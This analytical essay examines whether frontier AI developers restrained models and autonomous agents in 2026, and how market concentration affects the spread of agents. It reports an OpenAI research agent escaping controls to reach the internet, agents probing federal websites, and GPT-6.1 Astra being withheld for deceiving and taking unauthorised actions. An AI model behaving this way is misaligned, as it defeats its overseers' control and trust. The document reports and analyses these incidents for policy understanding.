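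OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, often while using tools. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a task that used $10 million of computing would need about $2 million more for monitoring.

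Despite the slowdown, OpenAI released Astra in early September, about two weeks after the statement. Customers then used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. For a while, a shortage of computing power probably kept more people from using Astra than any safety rule did.

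Later that month, a research agent reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's controls. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The Japanese press report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives these times and dates the resulting pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

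The full pause was probably shorter than those dates suggest. OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and "subsequently" extended the halt to its other work on its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt a few hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. On that timing, the full pause lasted about six days.

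The White House did not force OpenAI to stop. Condon quotes President Trump saying that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". But lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and OpenAI had just had to warn several federal agencies about its own agents, so a company worried only about its reputation might also have paused.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of motive, because it did not follow an accident. The company postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement,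 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

The commercial cost depends on what the next model would have earned. If it raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, launching it six weeks late would lose the company about $0.9 billion in revenue at October's run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic might well reduce that loss by using the spare computing power to serve customers in the meantime, since it must pay for much of that capacity anyway.

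Amodei (2026) also expects caution to bring some reward. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and rivals then copy those practices to compete for them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic. If this works, some restraint benefits the company. That restraint is then more likely to last, but each example of it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a real loss.

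### What a six-week delay postpones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of Anthropic's decision. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

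The main reason is presumably that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving training methods and working with existing models, and the next model can benefit from that work when its training begins.

The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more. Under this experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models stronger, until two weeks after the model is ready. Lifland predicts that keeping the rule throughout "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to every new model, so its effects can accumulate. Both forecasts depend on the rule staying in place, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

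An estimate of when a dangerous capability will arrive doesn't measure how safe it will be. Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. If that work prevented a theft of the weights, the six-week delay would be very valuable even if the capability arrived only two days later. Those two days would be close to the whole benefit if the work achieved little. The estimate also doesn't address whether other developers will copy Anthropic. If every leading company delayed training by six weeks, rivals would have less chance to use the time to catch up.

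Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks the measures fall far short. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Their disagreement is about the speed of progress. Neither the waiting period nor the estimate of its effect concerns how often a customer's agent must ask for approval.

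### Withheld models and blocked uses

In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear gain in finding them, so the danger was at least partly genuine.

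On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use such a model to restricting what users could do with it. Someone trying to break into a computer system would get less help from Fable 5, but a programmer could still leave it to repair a checkout page overnight.

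The government can hold back a model whether or not its developer wants to, as it did with some releases in 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar.

The suspension of Fable 5 also took away something customers were already using. In the voluntary cases, companies withheld models the public had never had, or paused work inside their own labs. This kind of restraint is much easier because no customer has to rebuild a product or ask for a refund. In another example, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but kept its existing models on sale.

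OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to restraining autonomy. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September; the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in order to finish a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

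Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had become more persistent, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful in an agent that works overnight, but it is dangerous if the agent tries to get around limits on what it is permitted to do.

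OpenAI could have released the model with a rule that a person approve each important action. Instead, it withheld the model entirely, which gave up more revenue than that would have, at least for a few weeks. This restraint limited what agents could do alone, because customers who wanted longer unsupervised work had to use the earlier Astra.

Still, commercial caution could explain the decision, since a business will not knowingly buy an agent that deceives it. The wait was also short. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and by 17 November Epoch AI was publishing test results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

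### Agents during the pauses

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September, the day after it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and while its training pause was still in force. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that the agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models but evidently did not extend to the models its customers were using.

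On 28 September OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Within two days, OpenAI had proposed stricter conditions for training, cancelled a model and begun selling agents that start work without a request. Dots had their own approval rules, but they still gave users a more autonomous product than they had the week before.

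Similarly, Anthropic published its guide to building always-on agents on 13 November, in the month when it had originally planned to begin pretraining. It also kept Claude Code's auto mode as the default. Neither company needed a stronger model to promote autonomy, as one would expect if there is a deployment overhang.

This does not make the companies hypocrites, because a developer might reasonably think that an untested model is dangerous inside its lab and that a tested one is safe enough to run unattended in a customer's office. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes this kind of staged approach. OpenAI contains models tightly during training, when it cannot yet trust their behaviour. Once it has tested them and released them to the public, it relies more on alignment, automatic filters and investigations after the fact.

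日本時事新聞 lists the four layers of protection in that document as alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring. These are mainly ways to make agents safe enough to work with less supervision. None of them sets how often an agent must consult a person, so a company could improve all four while requiring fewer human approvals.

Developers restricted their own agents more than their customers' agents. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In September it again stopped its most capable models from using tools. During these halts, some of its research agents could not act at all.

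日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also generally requires employees who use Codex to have a system called Auto-Review check the agent's actions and return risky ones to them. This limits autonomy directly but lightly, because an automatic reviewer decides which actions a person sees, and the agent doesn't have to ask before every command.

Developers set these internal limits even though they could gain a lot from autonomous research. The limits also protect the developers, because an agent that escapes from the lab can damage the company that built it, whereas customers' agents usually run on models the company has already tested.

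### The refusal over autonomous weapons

Anthropic's February dispute with the US defense department is the clearest case of a developer refusing to let a customer use its models autonomously. One of the uses Anthropic would not allow was in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, but it had not rejected them in principle.

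Anthropic went to court over the government's retaliation, including the supply-chain designation, and the case was still open when the company filed its prospectus in October.

OpenAI quickly announced a separate agreement with the department. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons either, but the clause it published applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Those rules do not ban autonomous weapons outright, and Anthropic had wanted its own limit in addition to them.

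A developer that refused alone could therefore keep its own model out of a use it objected to, but the customer could still get a frontier model from a rival. In the earlier calculation, restraint among equally good rivals holds only if all of them choose it. The weapons case fits this pattern less closely because OpenAI also accepted some limit. Anthropic's stand may have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for that limit, or OpenAI may have wanted it anyway.

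Anthropic could afford to anger a government customer with this refusal because most of its income came from businesses. Refusing those businesses unattended coding would cost it far more, because that is one of the main things they pay for.

In the same month as the dispute, Anthropic published the study in which it advised policymakers against requiring approval for every action an agent takes. The two positions are consistent, because someone can undo an agent's mistake in renaming a file, but a weapon that picks the wrong target kills people. Anthropic's refusal is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat agents in offices, where it thinks more autonomy is often safe.

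### Two readings of the record

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, and Anthropic delayed a training run although it had not had an accident. Both companies accepted delays in a close race, and no law required them to. These decisions count heavily against the view that frontier developers never want restraint. They also bear on a prediction by critics of the chokepoint argument, who said investors would not tolerate a company that might shelve a finished product for reasons of conscience.

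The sums involved are mostly unknown, and the delays were short. Some people inside the companies consider them inadequate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The cases show that developers have been willing to hold something back, but not how much a developer would give up if caution meant losing a year's lead or a large share of its customers.

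A reading that fits the record better is that developers restrain models while promoting agents. Even the companies' warnings are mostly about the pace of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His colleague Dean Ball warned about "self-sovereign" agents that earn their own money and escape human control, but that concern is compatible with accepting an agent that sends emails while its owner sleeps.

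Restraint of models and restraint of agents sometimes overlap. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model took actions nobody had authorised, and the company also stopped agents in its own lab from using tools. These decisions suggest that a developer will limit autonomy when it has direct evidence that a particular model misuses it, but they give much less reason to expect limits on agents that work well enough to sell.

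Stronger evidence would come from a developer restricting a product that people already use. For example, it might make a popular agent ask permission for more kinds of action, and keep that rule after customers began moving to a competitor. None of the voluntary decisions of 2026 tested a company in this way.

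## Whether concentration makes autonomy spread faster or slower

Even if no frontier developer wants restraint, concentration could slow the spread of autonomous agents, because firms with few competitors tend to charge more and sell less. Concentration could also speed the spread, because a large firm can make agents cheaply and offer them to hundreds of millions of people who already use its products. Economic theory supports both arguments, so the net effect depends on how much a firm gains from being large.

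### Why a monopolist sells less

Suppose people buy Q units of unsupervised agent work at price P, and demand is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs the seller 20.

Many small competitors would undercut one another until the price fell to 20, and would sell 80 units in total. A monopolist would maximize its profit, (100 − Q − 20) × Q, by selling 40 units at a price of 60. To sell more, it would have to lower the price of every unit.

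Three rivals fall in between if they behave as in Cournot's model, where each firm sets its own output given what the others produce. If two of them sell 40 units in total, the third makes a profit of (40 − *q*) × *q* from selling *q* units, which is highest when *q* is 20. All three are in the same position, so each sells 20, for a total of 60 at a price of 40. With *n* rivals, the total is 80*n*/(*n* + 1).

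Cournot's model fits frontier developers fairly well, because they commit to computing capacity years ahead. But if they had plenty of spare computing capacity and competed on price, just two equally good rivals could push the price down to 20, so having few suppliers doesn't guarantee low output.

A monopolist can also recover some of the lost sales by charging different customers different prices. In the example, it sells about 53 units with two prices and 60 with three, as many as the three rivals, as long as the customers willing to pay the most cannot switch to the cheap plan. Developers already sell agents this way. Axios reports that Meta launched Muse with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and that Wang expected the free tier to be enough for most people. OpenAI added a $500 plan to ChatGPT on the day it launched Dots.

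### When selling less does good

A monopoly's low output, normally the main complaint against it, can be an advantage when the product harms people who neither buy nor sell it. *Monopoly + Negative Externalities*, a set of course notes, credits the economist James Buchanan with making this point in 1969. Output is at the best level for society when the harm from each unit equals the monopolist's markup, the gap between its price and its cost.

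In the example, the markup is 60 − 20 = 40. If each unit of agent work also causes 40 of harm to outsiders, the best output for society is 40 units, the same amount the monopolist sells. The table gives the net benefit to society, counting buyers, sellers and outsiders, for several levels of harm.

| Harm to outsiders per unit | Best output | Competition sells 80 | Three rivals sell 60 | Monopolist sells 40 |
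|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 600 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | −1,600 | −600 | 0 |

Monopoly is the worst arrangement when agents are harmless and the best when they do a lot of damage. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities*, a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful side effect, while a less competitive one may produce too much or too little. The chapter adds that a tax equal to the harm corrects only the competitive market. With a tax of 40 per unit, competitors would sell the right amount, 40, but the monopolist would cut its output to 20.

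This effect is crude because a high price drives away the customers who value agents least, who are not necessarily the ones who use them dangerously. A family that would pay 50 for help with its bills gets no agent, while a fraudster who would pay 90 still buys one. The calculation also covers only how much agent work people buy and leaves out how often each agent asks for approval. A monopolist might sell fewer agents but make each one more autonomous to justify the price.

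### The conservationist's friend

Economists have asked a similar question about mines. Solow (1974), in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish text of a lecture on exhaustible resources, observed that a monopolist will generally use up a mine more slowly than a competitive industry facing the same demand. Monopoly therefore serves the aims of someone who wants resources to last longer than they would under competition.

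The result requires conditions that Solow did not spell out. According to Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, it depends on how the elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers respond to price) changes over time. A monopolist looks at marginal revenue, the income it gains from one more sale after lowering the price for everyone. Marginal revenue is half the price when the elasticity is 2 and three-quarters of the price when it is 4.

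Suppose ore sells for 100 this year and 110 next year, and the interest rate is 10%. Competitive owners do equally well whichever year they sell. If the elasticity of demand is 2 this year and 4 next year, a monopolist's marginal revenue is 50 this year and 82.5 next year. The 82.5 is worth 75 today, so the monopolist holds ore back. If elasticity stays the same and extraction costs nothing, it sells at the same rate as competitive owners would. If demand becomes less elastic, it sells sooner than they would. *Monopoly exploitation of an exhaustible resource* similarly finds cases in which a monopolist uses a resource faster than is best for society.

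The comparison with agents is loose in any case, because unmined ore can be sold later, while unsold computing time is lost. A data centre owner therefore has much less reason to delay sales than a mine owner.

A monopolist has more reason to delay a new product when that product would replace one it already sells. Suppose a company earns $60 million a year from a chatbot and could launch an agent that would earn $80 million a year but take all the chatbot's customers. The company would gain only $20 million a year by launching the agent, while a newcomer with no chatbot would gain the full $80 million. If running the agent cost $50 million a year, the newcomer would launch it and the monopolist would not. This reason to delay disappears once the monopolist expects someone else to launch the agent, because the monopolist would then lose the chatbot's customers anyway.

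### Fewer racers

Competition can also affect how carefully companies work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

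In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also runs more risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

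Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
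| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When *μ* is low, a team can overtake its rivals by skipping precautions, and extra teams make disaster more likely in every row. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams then reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

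If the teams know everyone's capability, extra teams always increase the danger. The leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead over the second team. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 allows full safety, but a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.4. The gap between the best two teams is likely to shrink as the number of teams grows.

Frontier developers are closest to this last case, since they can test one another's products and read the same benchmark results, though they know less about their rivals' unreleased models. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that developers would be more careful if there were fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, or at least to build trust and agree on common aims.

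The argument is weaker for agents sold to the public. In the model, one winner takes the whole prize, but several companies can sell personal agents at once, and one that launches three weeks late can still win customers. Also, the danger in the model comes from how a team builds its AI, not from how much users later let it do. A close race might tempt a developer to shorten an agent's testing or drop an approval step, but it need not. OpenAI was already behind Meta in personal agents when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it launched Dots on an older model the next day.

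### What large firms gain from size

So far we have assumed that every seller has the same costs and can reach the same customers. In practice, large firms often have lower costs because they can buy computing in bulk, design their own chips and spread the cost of securing an agent over many more users.

Suppose small, fragmented sellers have a unit cost of 60. Competition brings the price down to 60, and they sell 40 units. A monopolist with a unit cost of 10 sells (100 − 10)/2 = 45 units at a slightly lower price of 55, so agents now spread further under monopoly.

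Larger firms would need a very large cost advantage to sell more than the fragmented sellers do. The next table gives the unit cost they would need to get below.

| Unit cost of fragmented sellers | Units they sell | A monopolist sells more if its cost is below | Three rivals sell more if their cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 47 |
| 50 | 50 | Impossible | 33 |
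| 20 | 80 | Impossible | Impossible |

A monopolist has to cut a unit cost of 60 by two-thirds before it outsells the small firms, while three large competitors need to cut it by less than a quarter. If the three also cut their costs to 10, they would sell 67.5 units. A market with a few large competitors may therefore spread autonomy faster than either a monopoly or many small firms, because the competitors get most of the savings from size and still face some price competition. The market for agents in 2026 looks closer to this than to a monopoly.

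Reach works the same way as cost. If a seller reaches only a fraction of possible customers, it sells that fraction of what it would otherwise sell. At a unit cost of 20, small competitors known to 40% of the public would sell 0.4 × 80 = 32 units, and a monopolist known to everyone would sell 40. The monopolist sells more than the small competitors whenever it reaches more than twice as many people, while three large rivals need to reach only a third more people than the small competitors do.

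OpenAI and Meta can reach people who are not looking for an agent. Ortiz, the journalist who had been sceptical of agents, got her Dot after clicking a tab in the ChatGPT app at random. Meta lets people message Muse in WhatsApp, and advertised it as needing "no technical experience", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Targets Mass Market Automation With New Muse AI Agent*. A start-up would have to persuade the same people to look for its product and install it.

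A known brand may also make people more willing to give an agent access to their passwords and email. Meta's brand could make them more or less willing. The company offered more privacy options with Muse than with its earlier AI products, presumably because it expected some distrust.

Small builders are better off than the example suggests, because they can rent a frontier model through an API and so share in its developer's savings. But they mostly have to pay for the rest of the agent themselves. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers working alone keep rebuilding the same parts, such as web search and document reading, and proposes letting agents from many developers share each task.

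To test this, Hanjie and colleagues had AI models play developers and gave each group the same total budget. Some built specialised agents that scored no more than 35% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Working together, the specialised agents scored 70%, 12 percentage points above the median general-purpose agent and three above the best. On SealQA, which tests only web search, combined systems could do worse than a single developer's agent and cost more.

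Hanjie and colleagues simulated the developers, so the study cannot show whether real start-ups would cooperate this well. But it suggests that much of the disadvantage of fragmentation comes from agents that cannot work together. If common standards let small builders reuse one another's work, large firms would lose part of their advantage, and a fragmented market might spread autonomy quickly too.

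### From OpenClaw to Dots

The launches of 2026 give some idea of how large and small developers contribute to the spread of autonomy. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers, connect to an AI model and instruct through ordinary messaging apps. Its creator, the programmer Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. According to PYMNTS, there were reports in May that Meta was planning a similar consumer assistant that would be easier to use.

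| Date in 2026 | Agent | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| By February | OpenClaw | Anyone able to install it |
| 8 September | Muse | People in the United States, with a free tier |
| 29 September | Dots | ChatGPT Pro subscribers outside Europe, from $100 a month, and some businesses |
| November | Dots | Also a selected group of $20 Plus subscribers |
| 2 December | Dots | Plus subscribers worldwide |

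The original limits on Dots are in OpenAI's September release notes, and the November test is from Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Meta launched Muse about four months after its plan was reported. OpenAI followed three weeks later, and nine weeks after that it had cut the lowest subscription price that included a Dot by 80%. A start-up, Instinct, sells a similar agent.

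OpenAI could not have built Dots in response to Muse in three weeks, so the two companies must have been working on the same idea at the same time. Both may have learned from OpenClaw that people wanted such an agent. A large company with a reputation to protect has good reason to let someone else test demand first.

Outsiders and large firms both helped develop the personal agent. OpenAI had been selling agents since Operator in January 2025, and Meta may have started work on Muse before OpenClaw attracted attention, since Axios describes Muse as long in development. OpenClaw also needs a model to run on, and the strongest ones come from frontier developers. OpenClaw combined the pieces in an agent with wide access to its user's files and messages, when large companies were offering more limited products.

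OpenAI gained someone who knew what users of such an agent wanted when it hired Steinberger, though it is unclear how much of Dots came from him. OpenClaw remained available to everyone because its code was already public. A large company can slow a small rival by hiring its founder, but this works much less well when the product is open source.

### Comparing adoption

Meta has the clearest adoption figure. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts. That is about 230,000 new accounts a day since the launch, and a total of roughly one account for every 40 people in the two countries.

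OpenClaw's users are much harder to count, because people run it on their own machines and do not need an account with a central company. Its popularity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, is a poor substitute for a user count, because a star is only a bookmark and one person can download a program many times. The dates for Dots show who could have one and when, but not how many people had one.

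Still, Meta's figure is good evidence that a large firm can spread an agent very quickly. It would have been hard to gain 10 million users in six weeks with an agent that required them to install software and connect a model themselves.

The number of accounts doesn't measure how autonomous agents are, however. Someone may set up Muse, try it once and forget about it, and Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions. People who run OpenClaw can give it much more freedom. Suppose 200,000 people run an unrestricted agent that takes 100 unsupervised actions a day, and 10 million people use a large firm's more restricted agent, which takes five. The first group's agents take 20 million unsupervised actions a day and the second group's take 50 million. In this invented case, the large firm makes the average agent less autonomous, but its product takes most of the unsupervised actions.

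### Why Dots became cheaper

The efficiency improvements that let OpenAI offer Dots to Plus subscribers came partly from cheaper models. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began sending some of the agents' tasks to models that use less computing power. OpenAI says one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in its own test, which includes booking classes and ordering groceries.

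In the demand example, sales would grow after such a saving in any kind of market. If unit cost falls from 70 to 10, a monopolist raises output from 15 to 45, three rivals raise their combined output from 22.5 to 67.5, and many competitors raise theirs from 30 to 90. Output triples in each case, so we can infer little about the effect of concentration from Dots spreading faster once they were cheaper to run.

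Prices could be better evidence of how strong competition is, because the same saving leads the monopolist to cut its price by 35%, the three rivals by 58% and the many competitors by 86%. The price of the cheapest subscription with a Dot fell by 80%, which looks like strong competition, and Muse already had a free tier. The comparison is rough because the $20 plan already existed and covers much more than a Dot, and because OpenAI often gives new features to its most expensive plans first, as it did with Codex in 2025.

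OpenAI may also be charging less than its agents cost. Forlini cites reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, more than it had planned, and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. Large firms can sell at a loss for longer than small ones, which is another way concentration may speed up the spread of agents. If investors stop funding OpenAI, it may have to raise prices or limit use, which would slow the spread.

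### What one episode cannot show

Meta and OpenAI were competing throughout the launches of 2026, so those launches are a poor test of whether a single supplier would have been slower. Without Muse, OpenAI might have kept Dots in the $100 plan for longer, or it might have expanded them just as fast because it wanted the revenue.

It is also unknown what would have happened without the large firms. Instinct or another start-up might have produced an easier-to-use version of OpenClaw, but reaching 10 million people might have taken a few more months or several years. Models were improving rapidly at the time, which would have made any company's agents more popular.

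Europe is a possible comparison. OpenAI did not offer Dots to individuals in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland until December, because regulatory approval took longer, and Muse was at first available only in the United States. A researcher could check whether Europeans turned to OpenClaw and start-ups' agents in the meantime. If many did, the big companies mostly met demand that others would have met. If few did, the big companies' size and reach probably explain most of the spread.

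Other businesses can also slow the spread of agents, regardless of how many companies supply them. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A large developer might persuade such a company to cooperate, while an open-source project has nobody to negotiate for it. That would give large firms another advantage in spreading agents, but it is equally possible that Resy and others will refuse every developer's agents.

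### Whether the market will stay concentrated

Concentration can affect how fast autonomy spreads only while the market stays concentrated. In their *Minnesota Law Review* essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue against legal scholars who expect the market for AI models to end up with one or very few suppliers. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can serve a whole market more cheaply than two could. Railways were a classic case because a second line between the same towns would mostly have wasted money.

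Like a railway, a frontier model is expensive to build and cheap to use once, which can favor a single supplier. Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training is nonetheless small relative to the market it opens up. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for its users, against more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, one firm could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion in total, or about 17% more. A single supplier would be somewhat cheaper, but there is plenty of revenue to support a second.

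Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that followers catch up cheaply. They put the makers of open models about six months behind the leaders, and cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now build on that research without paying for it again.

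They also doubt that the most popular developer will pull ahead by collecting its users' data. Models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, so progress depends more on how well engineers design practice tasks than on how many people use the product.

If they are right, both effects of concentration are weaker than they look. A leading developer that charged high prices or insisted on more approvals would have only about six months before others could offer similar ability. Small builders would also have access to good, cheap models, so their costs would not be far above those of large firms. In the demand example, their unit cost would be closer to 20 than to 60, so a monopolist would spread autonomy more slowly than they would.

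The essay is about models, though, and personal agents may be harder to replace. OpenAI advertises that Dots learn what matters to their users and do things the way those users like. Someone who has spent a year teaching a Dot her habits and connecting it to her accounts would have to start again with another company's agent, even if its model were just as good. Firms that win these users early could keep them long after competitors have built better models.

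## Whether law, liability or agreement can supply the will to restrain

Frontier developers do not have to want to restrain agents if someone else can make them do it. Kraakman's accountant refuses to sign false accounts partly because he fears a lawsuit, and a government could give AI companies a similar reason to limit agents. On this view, it helps that frontier development is concentrated in a few firms, because they are much easier to supervise than thousands. A regulator that could carry out 20 inspections a year could inspect each of five frontier developers every three months, but would need 250 years to inspect 5,000 downstream builders once.

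The US government can restrain a frontier AI developer against its will. In June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the company thought the possible security problem did not justify this, SecurityWeek reports. That order restricted models, but a rule to restrain autonomy would have to cover what agents may do on their own. It might, for example, require a developer's agents to ask a person before any payment over $100, and require the developer to impose the same limit on builders who use its API.

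### Developers who ask for limits

On 9 September 2026 Axios described AI executives and researchers as urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, because they could not safely slow the race on their own. One of them was OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, whose *An Alien Mind* (2026) asks for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such standards exist.

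A company can sincerely want a limit that applies to every company, even if it would not adopt that limit alone. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to restrain their agents. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, counting both profit and fear of accidents.

| | Rival restrains | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 7 | 2 |
| Company does not | 9 | 5 |

Both companies prefer joint restraint, worth 7 to each, to no restraint, worth 5. But each does better by not restraining, whatever the other does. A fine of more than 3 for not restraining would make restraint the better choice for each, and both would welcome it. So if a developer doesn't restrain itself when others don't, that is weak evidence that it doesn't care about restraint. Asking for binding rules is some evidence that it cares.

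An essay calling for rules is not strong evidence of a company's motives, because the company can support rules in general and oppose each one in particular. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of doing this, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is a critic of the industry, but his charge is specific, and outside auditors are one of the enforcers Pachocki suggests. Both men could be right, since Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and does not run its lobbying. Expensive safety requirements might also suit a market leader, because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. Support for a particular bill that would cost the company money is better evidence of its motives.

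Pachocki's request is also mainly about training, as he wants companies to scale up their models only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. The same essay lists giving everyone a "personal AGI" as one of OpenAI's three priorities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could meet every safety standard he proposes and still sell an agent that never asks its user for anything. He does want people to stay involved when AI systems do AI research, so his proposals could limit the autonomy of the company's own research agents.

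The Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the US could not pause, because China would not. American states have gone further towards binding rules than the administration has.

### What the state laws cover

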